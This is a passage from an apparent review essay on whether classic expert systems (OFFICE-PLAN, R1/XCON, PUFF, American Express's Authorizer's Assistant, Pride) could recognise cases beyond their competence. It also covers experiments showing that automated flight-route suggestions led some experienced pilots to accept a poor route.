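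If the head accepts 12 square metres, the head can share the largest room with a non-smoking researcher. Two more researchers take the middle room and the smoker takes the smallest. The group would have to decide whether the head should accept that much space, and could also try to borrow a fourth room.

Voß and colleagues also aimed to identify critical parts of a problem and deal with them first, as the same case illustrates. The head needs 18 square metres and fits only in the largest room, while each researcher fits in any of the three. A program that places the researchers first may therefore fill the only room the head can use.

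The facts about the rooms may also be incomplete. In one of Karbach and Voß's examples, a room has two Macintoshes and a Sun workstation and is known to have no Qume terminal, but nobody has recorded whether it has a Symbolics machine. Under the closed-world assumption, the program would conclude that the room has none. OFFICE-PLAN could instead store the Symbolics machine as unknown, which would let a module report that the assignment depends on someone checking the room. However, the language GMD used for OFFICE-PLAN had no general method for reasoning with unknown values, so the developers had to program each such inference themselves.

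### Contradictory requirements

Karbach and Voß describe one working module, CONTRA-C, in detail. It looks for contradictions among the constraints before OFFICE-PLAN tries to satisfy them. In their example, one constraint puts Monika and Uli in the same room and another puts them in different rooms. A person sees the contradiction immediately, but "same" and "different" had no meaning in OFFICE-PLAN.

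CONTRA-C supplied the missing information as a fact about the constraints, that "same room" and "different rooms" are opposites. It then worked in four steps:

1. It searched the list of constraints for opposites that applied to the same people.
2. If it found any, it recorded that the problem contained inconsistent knowledge.
3. It asked the user to choose one constraint to remove from each contradictory pair.
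4. It removed the chosen constraints, and OFFICE-PLAN could continue.

CONTRA-C compared constraints only in pairs. Suppose Monika must share with Uli, Uli must share with Hans, and Monika and Hans must have different rooms. These constraints cannot all be met, but no two of them are opposites, so a list of opposites would not reveal the contradiction. Like the comparison of floor space, this test can prove that some problems have no solution but cannot show that the rest have one.

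### Knowledge-level reflection

CONTRA-C needed information about OFFICE-PLAN's constraints and when OFFICE-PLAN would use them, but not about how its constraint solver worked. Reinders, Vinkhuyzen and colleagues (1991) made this a general principle, which they called knowledge-level reflection. A second level of the program reasons about a separate model of the first. This model is selective, describing the knowledge that the first level uses but not the code that applies it. The name comes from the computer scientist Allen Newell's term "knowledge level", which he used for descriptions of a program that do not depend on its implementation.

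REFLECT based the structure of its models on KADS, a European method for designing knowledge-based systems. A KADS model of OFFICE-PLAN has three layers. The domain layer contains the employees, the rooms and their properties. The inference layer contains the basic steps, such as matching requirements with people and assigning people to rooms, and the task layer sets their order.

The second level has the same three layers, but its domain is the first-level program. In CONTRA-C, the domain layer contains the model of OFFICE-PLAN and the list of opposites, the inference layer contains the four steps above, and the task layer runs diagnosis before repair. Karbach and Voß regarded competence assessment as basically a diagnostic task, with the program and its current problem in place of a patient, so the second level could use ordinary expert-system methods.

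This differs from an older kind of reflection, in which a program inspects its own execution. A 3-LISP program, for example, could examine and change the state of the interpreter running it. That gives much finer control, but information about the interpreter would not directly help a module judge whether five people fit into three rooms.

A separate model also has to stay accurate. If OFFICE-PLAN removes a constraint and the model still contains it, CONTRA-C may report a contradiction that no longer exists. GMD's language, MODEL-K, mostly avoided this problem because developers wrote the model first and then added the code that made it run. The model was part of the program, so changing either one changed both. The second level still kept some working copies of the data, which MODEL-K normally updated whenever control passed between the levels.

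Someone also had to supply the knowledge about the program. Bredeweg (1992), in *Expertise in Qualitative Prediction of Behaviour*, a thesis by a member of the project, points out that knowledge engineers usually understand why their system solves some problems easily and fails on others. The program lacks this understanding, so it "enthusiastically" starts work on problems from outside its field. REFLECT in effect interviewed the knowledge engineers, the way those engineers had interviewed doctors and mechanics.

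### When the second level takes over

The designers also had to decide when the program should stop solving the problem and assess its own competence. van Harmelen (1989), in *On the Efficiency of Meta-level Inference*, had classified programs with two levels by where most of their activity takes place. At one extreme, the object level does nearly all the work and merely takes some instructions from the meta-level into account. At the other, the meta-level does nearly all the work by simulating the object level. In between are three mixed types, in which control passes back and forth. Karbach and Voß considered all three for REFLECT and found a drawback in each:

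| Type | When the meta-level acts | Drawback for REFLECT |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-act | Before or after every object-level step | Control switches more often than necessary |
| Crisis management | When the object level gets stuck | The object level must recognise the crisis, and the meta-level cannot prevent it |
| Subtask management | Between subtasks, which it chooses for the object level | A single meta-level has exclusive control |

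Van Harmelen places TEIRESIAS in the first group because its meta-rules pruned and ordered the list of rules before MYCIN tried them. Crisis management takes less computation, since the meta-level runs only when something goes wrong. It would help with the flooded engine, for which the car program finds no applicable rule, but not with the electric car, because the program never gets stuck and the meta-level would never run.

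Karbach and Voß wanted a library of small specialists, such as one for feasibility and one for contradictions, that developers could combine as needed. So they added a separate scheduler to subtask management, which could call any specialist or any task in OFFICE-PLAN. A developer who added a specialist would have to change the schedule but not the other specialists. The scheduler could also run a feasibility test before the search began, which crisis management could not do.

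Every assessment takes time and saves time overall only if it prevents enough wasted work. Van Harmelen measured the overhead in one type of system near the meta-level extreme and found that it was a significant problem. It should have been less of a problem in REFLECT, because OFFICE-PLAN ran its own code and the specialists ran only when the scheduler called them.

### What the project built and tested

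Karbach and Voß report that the project built ten specialists for OFFICE-PLAN:

| Specialist | What it did |
|---|---|
| FEASI | Compared the resources a problem required with those available |
| CONTRA-R, CONTRA-C | Found and removed contradictory requirements and constraints |
| RED-R, RED-C, RED-CF, SIMPLE-D | Simplified the problem by removing redundancies and reducing the options to consider |
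| COMIC | Divided problems that were too complex and combined the partial solutions |
| TACKLE-TIME | Limited the search time and the number of solutions |
| CASY | Looked for an earlier case that could replace the whole search |

FEASI and the two CONTRA modules tested whether a problem had a solution. The other seven mainly made problems easier or faster to solve. None of the ten listed modules was devoted to missing or unreliable knowledge, although the 1990 architecture included such a module.

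The reported results are mostly about how easily developers could add a second level. According to CORDIS, the project's experiments showed that this required little or no change to the original program. In one experiment, a reflective module combined several existing diagnostic systems into a more powerful one without changing the individual systems. The entry says only that "one may expect" to be able to use the same module with different programs. A library of such modules was still an aim for Karbach and Voß.

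Neither source reports how often FEASI missed a problem that had no solution, how much time the specialists saved, or whether the people who allocated rooms found their advice useful. The project showed only that a program could contain explicit tests of its ability to solve a problem, and that some of these tests worked on examples. This is weaker evidence than MYCIN's blind evaluation provided.

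Bredeweg's thesis designs more than it implements. It sets out a sequence of questions about GARP, a program that predicts how physical systems behave: whether GARP can understand the form and meaning of the problem description, whether the problem has a solution in principle, and whether GARP can find that solution. GARP already had a function for the first question, but Bredeweg called the rules for the later ones tentative and left the quality of the solution out of the research. The project had tried some examples in experiments, but implementing a reflective problem solver needed further research.

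### Too many requirements and the wrong kind of case

The group that needs 50 square metres but has 46 poses a problem that nobody can solve as stated, so referring the case to a human planner would help only if the planner could negotiate a compromise. By contrast, a person could solve the electric car's problem simply by unplugging the cable, but the program cannot find that solution.

The same thing could happen in OFFICE-PLAN. Suppose the head has accepted 12 square metres, and one of the non-smoking researchers uses a wheelchair that fits only through the door of the largest room. A planner would put this researcher there with the head, and everyone would have a suitable place. But Karbach and Voß describe a room only by its number, size, research group and equipment. The program has no term for door width, so it might just as well put the researcher in the middle room. FEASI would find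 enough space and CONTRA-C would find no contradiction, so neither would give a reason to refer the case.

OFFICE-PLAN's specialists mainly addressed the problem of too many requirements. They were suited to reuse because comparing totals or finding opposites requires little knowledge of offices. Karbach and Voß suggest that the underlying model could also assign hotel guests to rooms or hospital patients to beds. With patients, however, a planner has to consider infections and the care that each ward can provide. A specialist that only compared the number of patients with the number of beds would not detect that the program lacked this knowledge. It could do so only if someone gave it knowledge of hospitals, which would make it less general.

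Bredeweg's question about what a problem description means comes closest to a scope check, but it has the same weakness, because someone must first write down what the program's terms cover. The later questions would not help with the electric car, because they start from a conflict the program has already found, such as inconsistent or missing knowledge. Bredeweg acknowledges that some gaps are "almost impossible" for the program to spot. GARP builds its predictions from partial models, which describe how parts of a system behave, and nothing in the program shows when one is missing. Bredeweg suggests checking that every type of component has at least one partial model. Like COVER's check for unused inputs, this could find gaps only among things the developers had listed.

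### The 1996 proposal

Lecoeuche and colleagues (1996), in *Competence in Human Beings and Knowledge-Based Systems*, proposed a "competence assessment module" as a standard part of an expert system, alongside the module that explains its answers. They cite the work on OFFICE-PLAN, but their aim was broader. They wanted a program that could detect the limits of its knowledge and hand over a task when it was "out of its depth". One part of the module would monitor the system and another would modify it when necessary.

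They attributed brittleness mainly to the way knowledge engineers organise an expert's knowledge. The engineer has good reasons for choosing a structure, but the program receives only the structure, so it cannot detect when those reasons no longer apply. They expected rule-based systems to be especially difficult to assess because rules omit these reasons. Even for more suitable kinds of system, they judged the module to be "rather some way off".

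Lecoeuche and colleagues also doubted that a system could judge its competence entirely from within. They compared outdated expertise to a hedgehog's habit of rolling into a ball when frightened, which stopped working well once there were cars. People are more likely to notice that their skills are out of date because others comment on their decisions, so the module should use feedback from users as well as internal monitoring. The owner of the electric car could report that the battery was fine and the cable was plugged in. That report would be the program's first evidence that its diagnosis was wrong, although it would come after the advice.

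## Did systems in real use recognise cases they could not handle?

Companies and hospitals had been using expert systems daily for more than fifteen years when Lecoeuche and colleagues proposed their module in 1996. Developers' accounts of several of these systems describe what happened when the rules did not cover a case. Usually a person caught the problem while checking the program's output, or the organisation had already arranged to keep such cases from the program. A few programs ran their own checks, but most of these looked for something narrower than a gap in the rules.

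### R1 and its supervisors

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from hundreds of components when ordering a computer, so for most orders someone had to work out afresh which parts the machine needed and where they should go. R1, a rule-based program later called XCON, began doing this job for the VAX-11/780 computer in January 1980. It added any parts an order lacked and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together.

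In *The Formative Years*, McDermott (1981) recounts that when he built R1 at Carnegie Mellon University, he first meant it to check its own work. Some rules would propose the next step in a configuration and others would accept or reject it. He also expected to need rules that would recognise when a configuration was going wrong and correct the program's course. But he found that with enough knowledge at each step, R1 could place the components one after another without having to move any of them later. The tests seemed unnecessary, and when the team rewrote the program in 1980, they removed about 100 rules that tested whether R1 had achieved a goal.

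R1's design was efficient when its knowledge was complete. R1 divided the job into subtasks and treated a subtask as finished once none of its rules applied. A missing rule could therefore end a subtask early, and nothing within the subtask would distinguish this from success. When two rules applied, R1 preferred the more specific one, so if nobody had written the specific rule, R1 applied the general one. Many specific rules were needed. The prototype could configure simple orders with about 250 rules, but R1 had about 750 five months later, and McDermott was surprised that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

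DEC relied on people to find R1's mistakes. In October and November 1979, six experts examined its output for the 50 most recent orders, spending about an hour on each after the first two. They found 12 mistakes, which McDermott and a DEC engineer corrected between batches. If each mistake was in a different order, R1 configured 76% of the orders correctly, just above the 75% that the project had promised. Ten of the mistakes concerned finer details than DEC's own staff worked out when they configured a system, so a reviewer who compared R1's diagrams with a person's plan could easily have missed them.

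In routine use, the technical editor who had previously configured the VAX-11/780s became R1's "supervisor". This person inspected the diagrams and gave the correct ones to the technicians who assembled the machines. As more plants began to use R1, DEC introduced a form for reporting problems, and from May to December 1980 the supervisors filed one for about 40% of orders. An engineer sorted the reports into five classes of roughly equal size:

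- an incorrect description of a component in the data base
- incorrect configuration rules
- incomplete configuration rules
- an error in the data that someone had entered
- a mistake by the person who filed the report

If the classes were equal, R1's own rules and data would have been at fault in about 24% of orders. This is close to the validation result, but many people at DEC had expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon after the validation. Incomplete rules would account for about 8% of orders, which is a rough estimate of the share outside R1's coverage. In McDermott's account, these reports came from the supervisors, not R1.

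R1 could itself detect incomplete orders, which made up about 20% of the total, because its rules specified what each component required. At first it added the missing parts. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made the diagrams useless for assembly, because the plant preferred to build what it could and ask the customer about the rest. The team then changed R1 to configure such orders a second time, leaving out any component that depended on a missing part. This separated what the plant could build from what someone had to discuss with the customer, but the gaps R1 detected were in the orders and not in its own rules.

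An unstated assumption in the rules was harder to detect. R1's rules assumed "typical use", much as the car program assumed a combustion engine, because most orders did not include the computer's intended use. Customers who bought many nearly identical systems sometimes needed a different arrangement, and a group at DEC wrote guidelines for these "project orders". Until late 1980 R1 had no way to use the guidelines, so given only the list of parts, it would have configured a project order for typical use.

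Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 the program had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97% of the orders for VAX-11 systems. They don't explain what happened to the rest, or whether someone still inspected every diagram. They do say that the technical editors now spent their time on the interesting problems, which suggests that at least some unusual orders still went to a person.

McDermott expected R1 to go on making occasional mistakes, as human experts do. He worried that its supporters at DEC saw it as an ordinary program that might one day be finished and free of bugs. He also doubted whether a large corporation would be ready to give much responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

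### PUFF and the physiologist

PUFF, the lung-function program that CENTAUR was meant to improve on, also had a person checking its output. It went into routine use at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco in 1979. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) report in *PUFF* that the program had interpreted over 4,000 cases, at about ten patients a day. The laboratory's computer supplied the test results and PUFF wrote a report. A physiologist then read it, edited it if necessary, and printed it for a physician to sign.

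The physiologists accepted about 85% of the reports without changes. Most of the changes to the other 15% added a comparison with the patient's earlier visits, which PUFF had no way to represent, so the 15% is not an error rate. Aikins and colleagues print two reports on the same woman, one dictated by an expert in 1976 and one produced by PUFF in 1980. Her total lung capacity was 129% of the predicted value in 1976 and 130% in 1980, and the volume she could blow out in the first second went from 66% to 68%. PUFF's report gives essentially the same diagnosis as the expert's, but does not mention that her results had hardly changed in four years.

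PUFF's developers knew of this limit, so they could have written a simple scope check for it. The program would only have needed to find out whether the patient had been tested before and then flag the report for the physiologist. Since the physiologist read every report anyway, the check would have saved little work.

Unfamiliar cases were a more serious problem. Aikins and colleagues state that PUFF could not recognise when a case differed in some important way from typical patterns. They expected the laboratory's staff to handle unexpectedly complex cases and correct interpretations that seemed wrong, so they wanted the reports to be detailed enough for a physiologist to recognise an incorrect diagnosis.

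The setting also kept many unsuitable cases away from PUFF. Its data came from a single laboratory, and the developers chose the task partly because interpreting the tests required little knowledge from other fields. MYCIN's advice had often suffered because it lacked knowledge of the patient's other diseases. In a test on 144 cases, PUFF agreed with its own expert on 96% of diagnoses and with an outside physician on 89%, while the two doctors agreed with each other on 92%. Diagnoses that differed by one degree of severity counted as agreement, unless one of them was "normal". Aikins and colleagues did not test whether anything in PUFF's output distinguished the cases on which it disagreed with the doctors.

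### Referral at American Express

American Express's main computer approved most card charges without help but referred some to a human authorizer. Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, says this typically happened because the card-holder had not paid for any previous charges, or because the size or frequency of the purchases might suggest fraud. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the example of a $5,000 Oriental rug.

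In the late 1980s the company introduced the Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system that used the knowledge of experienced authorizers to assess these charges. In validation tests it handled 96.5% of them correctly, against an average of 85% for human authorizers. Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson (1992), in *The Credit Assistant*, describe the route that a charge took by then:

1. The main system processed the charge or passed it to the Authorizer's Assistant.
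2. The Authorizer's Assistant resolved the charge if it could.
3. If it could not, it sent the charge to a human authorizer, with advice and a recommendation.

Of the systems in routine use described here, the Authorizer's Assistant had the clearest procedure for passing a case to a person. But the reasons Kingston lists for extra scrutiny concern the risk of the charge, not whether the rules cover it. If a thief bought the same sorts of things as the card-holder, at the same rate, the main system would have neither of those reasons to scrutinise the charges. Dzierzanowski and colleagues do not explain how the Authorizer's Assistant determined that it could not resolve a charge, so we cannot tell whether it tested for gaps in its own rules.

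Referring a case to a person could make up for some gaps that the program had no terms to describe. According to Kingston, the Authorizer's Assistant could not draw conclusions from the name of a shop or restaurant, or make allowances for an explanation such as "It's winter, and my wife has had a baby prematurely". But it could suggest questions for the authorizer to ask the card-holder by telephone. If the charge had reached a person, an authorizer who heard about the baby could take it into account.

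American Express wanted fewer charges referred. Dzierzanowski and colleagues list "referral reduction" among three broad uses for expert systems at the company. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reported that the Authorizer's Assistant did the work of 700 authorizers and saved an estimated tens of millions of dollars.

A companion program, the Credit Assistant, went into use across the United States in December 1991. Statistical models picked out accounts that seemed risky, and when an analyst opened one, the program recommended an action, from another review in a few weeks to cancelling the card. Dzierzanowski and colleagues list a control panel for managers among the program's strengths. If the workload was unexpectedly high, managers could use it to give the program more authority to resolve certain cases without a person.

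The division of cases between program and analyst therefore depended partly on how busy the office was. Chow's rule could justify this, because it refers a case when the probability of error exceeds a threshold that rises with the cost of a referral. If a backlog doubles that cost, a threshold of .05 becomes .10, and the program should keep more cases. But applying the rule requires an estimate of how likely the program is to be wrong, and Dzierzanowski and colleagues do not mention one. The extra authority did not add any rules, so the same cases would still have been outside the program's coverage on a busy day, and an analyst would have been less likely to look at them.

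### Asking the designer when the advice runs out

Xerox's Pride, which helped engineers design the mechanisms that carry paper through a copier, had its own check for one kind of difficulty. According to Bobrow and colleagues, its developers assumed that some design knowledge would be missing at every stage of its development, so they built an assistant for engineers to work with rather than an automatic designer.

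Pride stored the requirements on a design as constraints, each of which could include advice on what to change if the design violated it. One constraint applied to a pair of rollers, a driver and an undriven idler. If the idler was wider than 50 mm, it had to be more than 1.2 times as wide as the driver. A 52 mm idler was therefore too narrow for a 45 mm driver, which needed an idler wider than 54 mm. The constraint's advice was to widen the idler or, if that was impossible, narrow the driver. If no wider idler was available and another constraint ruled out a narrower driver, Pride had no advice left to try and asked the engineer for guidance.

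This resembles what van Harmelen called crisis management, with a person in place of the second level of the program. This approach works when the program gets stuck, and Pride can get stuck only on a constraint that someone has entered. If nobody had recorded that a wider idler would rub against a neighbouring part, Pride could widen the idler and treat the problem as solved. Pride was still in testing when Bobrow and colleagues described it, and Xerox expected to start using it in 1986, so its record in routine use is unknown.

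Engineers, physiologists and authorizers could judge the advice they received, but the buyers of another program that Kingston describes may have been less able to. The management consultancy Robson Rhodes developed a program that advised employers on dismissing staff under UK law, and had sold over 100 copies by mid-1988. It assessed whether a tribunal was likely to consider a dismissal unfair and how much compensation the employer would have to pay. It could explain its terms and why it needed a fact, but a manager using it for immediate advice presumably had no employment lawyer checking each answer. Kingston does not describe what the program did with cases its rules did not cover.

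### How rare was self-flagging?

The developers' accounts give the following picture:

| System | What happened to a difficult case | Who or what drew the line | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A supervisor found the fault in the diagrams | A person who checked the output | Problem reports on about 40% of orders in 1980 |
| PUFF | A physiologist edited the report | A person who checked every report, and the choice of one laboratory's cases | About 85% of reports unchanged |
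| Authorizer's Assistant | A human authorizer received any charge left unresolved | A built-in procedure, with criteria that are only partly known | No referral rate reported |
| Credit Assistant | An analyst received a recommendation | The analyst, and managers who set the program's authority | No override rate reported |
| Pride (in testing) | The program asked the engineer for guidance | The program's check of its stored constraints | None reported |

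Only PUFF's developers say outright that their program could not recognise an unusual case. The evidence on R1 is nearly as strong, since its design left out tests that might have caught a faulty configuration, and people reported the gaps in its rules. The Authorizer's Assistant did pass cases on, but it is unclear whether gaps in its knowledge were the reason.

Buchanan, and Bobrow and colleagues, stated more broadly that expert systems lacked knowledge of their own limits. These were well-informed judgements, but neither was a count of deployed systems.

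Developers may also have left simple checks out of their papers. They mostly wrote about how a program reasoned, and might not have thought a few lines of code that rejected an unknown part number were worth mentioning. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was a check of this kind, and McCarthy mentions it only in passing. The papers therefore do not prove that deployed systems in general lacked such checks. It is safer to conclude that R1 and PUFF relied mainly on people to notice unsuitable answers.

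### Choosing the task

Developers also limited the cases a program would face by choosing its task carefully. Bobrow and colleagues recommend tasks that take an expert an hour or two. Simpler technology can probably do a task that takes only a few minutes, and a task that takes more than a few hours probably requires too much knowledge. They warn against tasks that depend mainly on common sense, which they call a "tar pit". Tasks that require a program to understand English, complicated spatial relations or people's intentions are also poor candidates.

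Their other criteria favour routine work. Developers should have access to experts who deal with the problem regularly, and should collect five to ten test cases at the start. A problem that comes up only once every six months will not provide enough cases, and those cases may have little in common. Bobrow and colleagues once considered building an expert system to design device controllers, but rejected the project because each controller had unique requirements.

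These criteria serve as a scope check before anyone writes a rule, excluding whole fields in which most cases are unusual. McDermott later thought that R1 would probably not have survived at DEC if he had started with the company's PDP-11 computers. The PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components as the VAX-11/780, and the constraints on how they fitted together were more ambiguous. DEC added other models after R1 had become established and DEC's staff had learned to extend the rules.

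American Express chose a task that fits the criteria less well. An authorizer has to judge whether a card-holder intends to pay, and Kingston's example of the premature baby involves both common sense and human intentions. The company could still automate much of the work because it kept human authorizers for the charges the program did not resolve.

Bobrow and colleagues point out that medicine divides its knowledge among specialties, and that doctors also refer a patient to another specialist when a problem reaches the limits of their own knowledge. Organisations could copy this division by giving a program a narrow task. Referral was harder to copy because it requires someone to recognise those limits while dealing with a particular patient. At Pacific Medical Center, recognising them was part of the physiologist's job.

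Even a narrow task contains unfamiliar cases. R1 was configuring only VAX-11 computers when the supervisors filed reports on 40% of its orders, and McDermott explained that R1 had encountered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders by the end of validation. The task itself can also change. Xerox spent three months on Darn, a prototype for diagnosing faults in a disk unit that was taking up 30–50% of a repair group's resources. External factors then interrupted the project for three months, and by the time work resumed, a simpler disk had replaced the troublesome one and made the rules obsolete. The developers could hardly miss this change because the whole product had been replaced. If only some of the disks had changed, someone would have had to notice which cases the old rules no longer fitted.

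## What happened to users when the system did not know it was wrong?

DEC and Pacific Medical Center relied on people to catch the mistakes of R1 and PUFF. This works only if someone who has just read a program's answer can still recognise that it is wrong. Woods (1985) pointed out in *Cognitive Technologies* that researchers knew very little about how well people do this. In the 1990s, a group centred on Ohio State University tested this ability in airline pilots and in the technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood. Several experienced pilots accepted a poor route from a program even though they had the knowledge to reject it. The technologists did better with a program that commented on their work than with one that did part of the work for them.

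### The user as a filter

Woods described a typical session with an expert system of the time. The program asks for data and offers a solution, the user may ask for an explanation, and the user then accepts or overrides the solution. The designers have given the user two jobs, collecting facts for the program and filtering out its poor answers. They have usually put much more thought into helping users collect facts than into helping them filter answers.

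The user is responsible for the outcome but has little control over how the program reaches its answer. Woods warned that some users might therefore reject everything the program recommends, while others might accept everything because the consequences for them of wrongly overriding it would be too severe. Referral to a human specialist normally avoids this problem because the specialist takes over both responsibility for the case and the authority to decide it.

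Woods suggested analysing how users filter a program's answers as a signal detection problem, which distinguishes how well users can tell right answers from wrong ones and how much evidence they need before overriding the program. Telling users to be more sceptical lowers only the amount of evidence they need, so they reject more wrong answers but also more right ones. Telling the answers apart takes expertise, which Woods worried people would lose if a program did most of their problem-solving.

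### Three versions of a flight-planning aid

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots used a prototype, the Flight-Planning Test Bed, to change an aircraft's route during a flight, for example to avoid a storm. It displayed the current weather, a one-hour forecast and up to four possible routes on a map, and listed the fuel, arrival time and turbulence for each route. The prototype searched for the shortest route that met certain limits instead of applying an expert's rules, but it could go wrong in the same way as a rule base because its designers had built in an assumption that did not always hold.

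Ten pilots used each of three versions:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigational fixes (named points on the map), and the program worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes.
- The constraints version also let the pilot set the most turbulence and precipitation to allow, and ask the program for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, and it also proposed a route of its own at the start of each case, with limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

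Each session took about three hours, half of which was training. Every pilot talked aloud while working through the same four cases in the same order. In three of the cases, every route a pilot chose was acceptable, though some wasted fuel. The researchers included Case 3 because the program's automatic suggestion was bad.

### A forecast treated as fact

In Case 3, the aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, and scattered thunderstorms covered a large area ahead. Some reached 43,000 feet, well above the aircraft's maximum of 33,000, so the pilot had to go around them. With the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, the program suggested a route to the east that went between two severe storms and passed very close to the forecast position of an intense one. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation, it suggested a better route to the west.

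The program suggested the eastern route because it treated the forecast as certain, including any gap between two storms. But summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown and merged. The program's advice depended on the unwritten condition that the forecast was right, much as rule 1 of the car program depended on the car having a combustion engine, which the mechanic never wrote down.

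Unlike the owner of the electric car, the pilots were experts, and they had the current weather and the forecast on the screen in front of them. That makes Case 3 a fairly favourable test of human review. The results were as follows:

| Version | Source of the routes | Chose the eastern route | Worked out routes of more than one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | The pilot | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
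| Constraints | The pilot, or the program on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | The program at the start, then either | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A NASA report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states the main result more dramatically. It says that one of the designs caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor change of route. The actual numbers were four pilots and one. If the design made no difference, and five of these 20 pilots would have gone east whichever design they used, the probability that at least four of the five would be in the automatic group by chance is about 15%. Layton and colleagues give significance tests for several other differences but not for this one.

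The experiment also gives little evidence on whether the timing of the suggestion matters, because the results for the constraints and automatic versions differ by only one pilot. The larger difference is between pilots who could get a route from the program and those who could not.

### Why experienced pilots accepted the route

Layton and colleagues thought that labels such as "overreliance" were too shallow to explain what the pilots in the automatic group did, and their records of what the pilots said and did support this. Nine of the ten pilots in that group looked at more than one kind of route in detail, though the program had given them a head start by drawing one. Several of those who chose to go east had first produced the western route themselves.

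One pilot compared the program's suggested eastern route with the original flight plan before looking at any weather. He later sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence at altitudes up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he dropped the western route and accepted the program's. In an interview afterwards, he told the researchers he would prefer to go west.

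According to Layton and colleagues, pilots in cases like this rejected the western route because of a single fault, when they should have compared it as a whole with the eastern route, which the program had suggested. They then accepted the eastern route because it was the only one left, without testing it for faults in the same way. They showed no sign of asking what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved.

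Case 1 shows how sketching could prompt that question. A flight from Portland to the Chicago area had to avoid a line of storms, and all 30 pilots chose to pass north of it. In each of the other two groups, nine of the ten pilots took the program's route, which turned south again soon after passing the storms. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed further north (the difference between the versions was significant at the .004 level). The sketchers had to pick the route one leg at a time. To choose the next leg from a certain fix, they zoomed in on the map and could then see that one possible leg ran close to the forecast storm. Some of them wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved north. Nearly all the other pilots looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

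Both routes were reasonable in Case 1, so the pilots who took the program's route were no worse off. The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make people think less about uncertain forecasts, but they failed to notice that this applied to Case 1. They admitted that they had "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots in the automatic group by overlooking the same thing.

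Sketching did not always protect the pilots. Only one sketcher chose the eastern route in Case 3, and he built it himself. At each fix he picked the next leg that seemed to keep him clear of the nearest storm, and he ended up between the two severe ones. He never compared east with west, and he too said afterwards that west was clearly better. A person can therefore reach the program's bad answer without its help, so making people do more of the work does not guarantee that they will avoid it.

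### What the suggestions were worth

In other cases, some sketchers chose worse routes without the program's suggestions. In Case 2, pilots could pass north or south of a storm. The storm looked smaller to the south, but there were headwinds there and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers never looked at the winds. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, as the program suggested. In Case 3, another sketcher flew east around the whole storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

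A rough calculation can weigh these effects against each other. Compared with sketching alone, the automatic version raised the share of pilots who chose the dangerous route in Case 3 from 10% to 40%, and lowered the share who chose the inefficient route in Case 2 from 40% to zero. Suppose that a fraction q of flights are like Case 3 and the rest are like Case 2, and that a route between severe storms is 100 times as bad as eight wasted minutes. The suggestions then do more good than harm if

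100 × .3 × q < .4 × (1 − q),

which means that q must be below about .013, or one flight in 76. The figure of 100 is invented and the percentages come from groups of ten, so nobody should plan an airline around this. It does show that the value of the suggestions depends heavily on how often the program meets a case outside its competence, and that is what a program with no knowledge of its limits cannot report.

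Case 4 gave no clear result. The program suggested passing north of an isolated storm near Dallas, a route that saved about 2% of the fuel but went against the pilots' usual rule of flying upwind of thunderstorms. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups. About a third of all the pilots thought the southern route was worth the extra three minutes. There was no agreed right answer, so a pilot who overrode the program was not necessarily correcting a mistake.

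Layton and colleagues suggested that the program could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose. They also proposed an alert for routes that passed too close to a developing problem, or a check that would stop the program from displaying them. Such a check is a form of abstention. It would have worked in Case 3, but only because the researchers now knew that uncertain forecasts were the problem. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes the program displayed and overlook a better one that it had missed.

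### The follow-up with dispatchers

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, extended the work to 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground. The paper also covers 30 pilots and three versions of the planning tool, presumably those of the 1994 experiment, so the dispatchers are the new evidence. Its conclusion is stronger than the first paper's. A program's recommendation early in a person's own work on a problem can change how the person assesses the situation as well as how they compare possible solutions. A poor recommendation at that stage can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

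This undermines the usual argument for keeping a person in charge. Smith, McCoy and Layton call the person a "safety valve" for brittleness, whether it comes from a situation nobody anticipated, a model the designers deliberately simplified, a failure to foresee how the program would behave, or a mistake in building it. The person can only serve this purpose if their judgment is independent of the program's. If the program's suggestion has already shaped how the pilot sees the weather, the pilot's approval partly reflects the program's own reasoning.

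Both studies used a prototype that the pilots and dispatchers did not work with every day. Woods had suggested that people might learn where a particular machine tends to go wrong, and a pilot who had used the program for a year might have known not to trust it around Texas thunderstorms. But the pilots in the automatic group had already seen two good suggestions before Case 3, and a year of good suggestions might have made them check even less.

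### A program that waits for the user's answer

The group also worked with blood banks. Before some transfusions, a technologist has to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with red cells whose antigens (the markers that antibodies bind to) are known, and works out from the pattern of reactions which antibodies could be present.

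*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, put online by the journal in 2020) describes a pilot study with 32 certified technologists that compared two roles for an expert system. In the first, the program completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked it to. In the second, the technologists did the whole analysis themselves and the program criticised their work as they went along. The first role led to 29% more errors than the second. This figure doesn't show whether completing subtasks was better or worse than giving no help, because the study compared the two roles only with each other.

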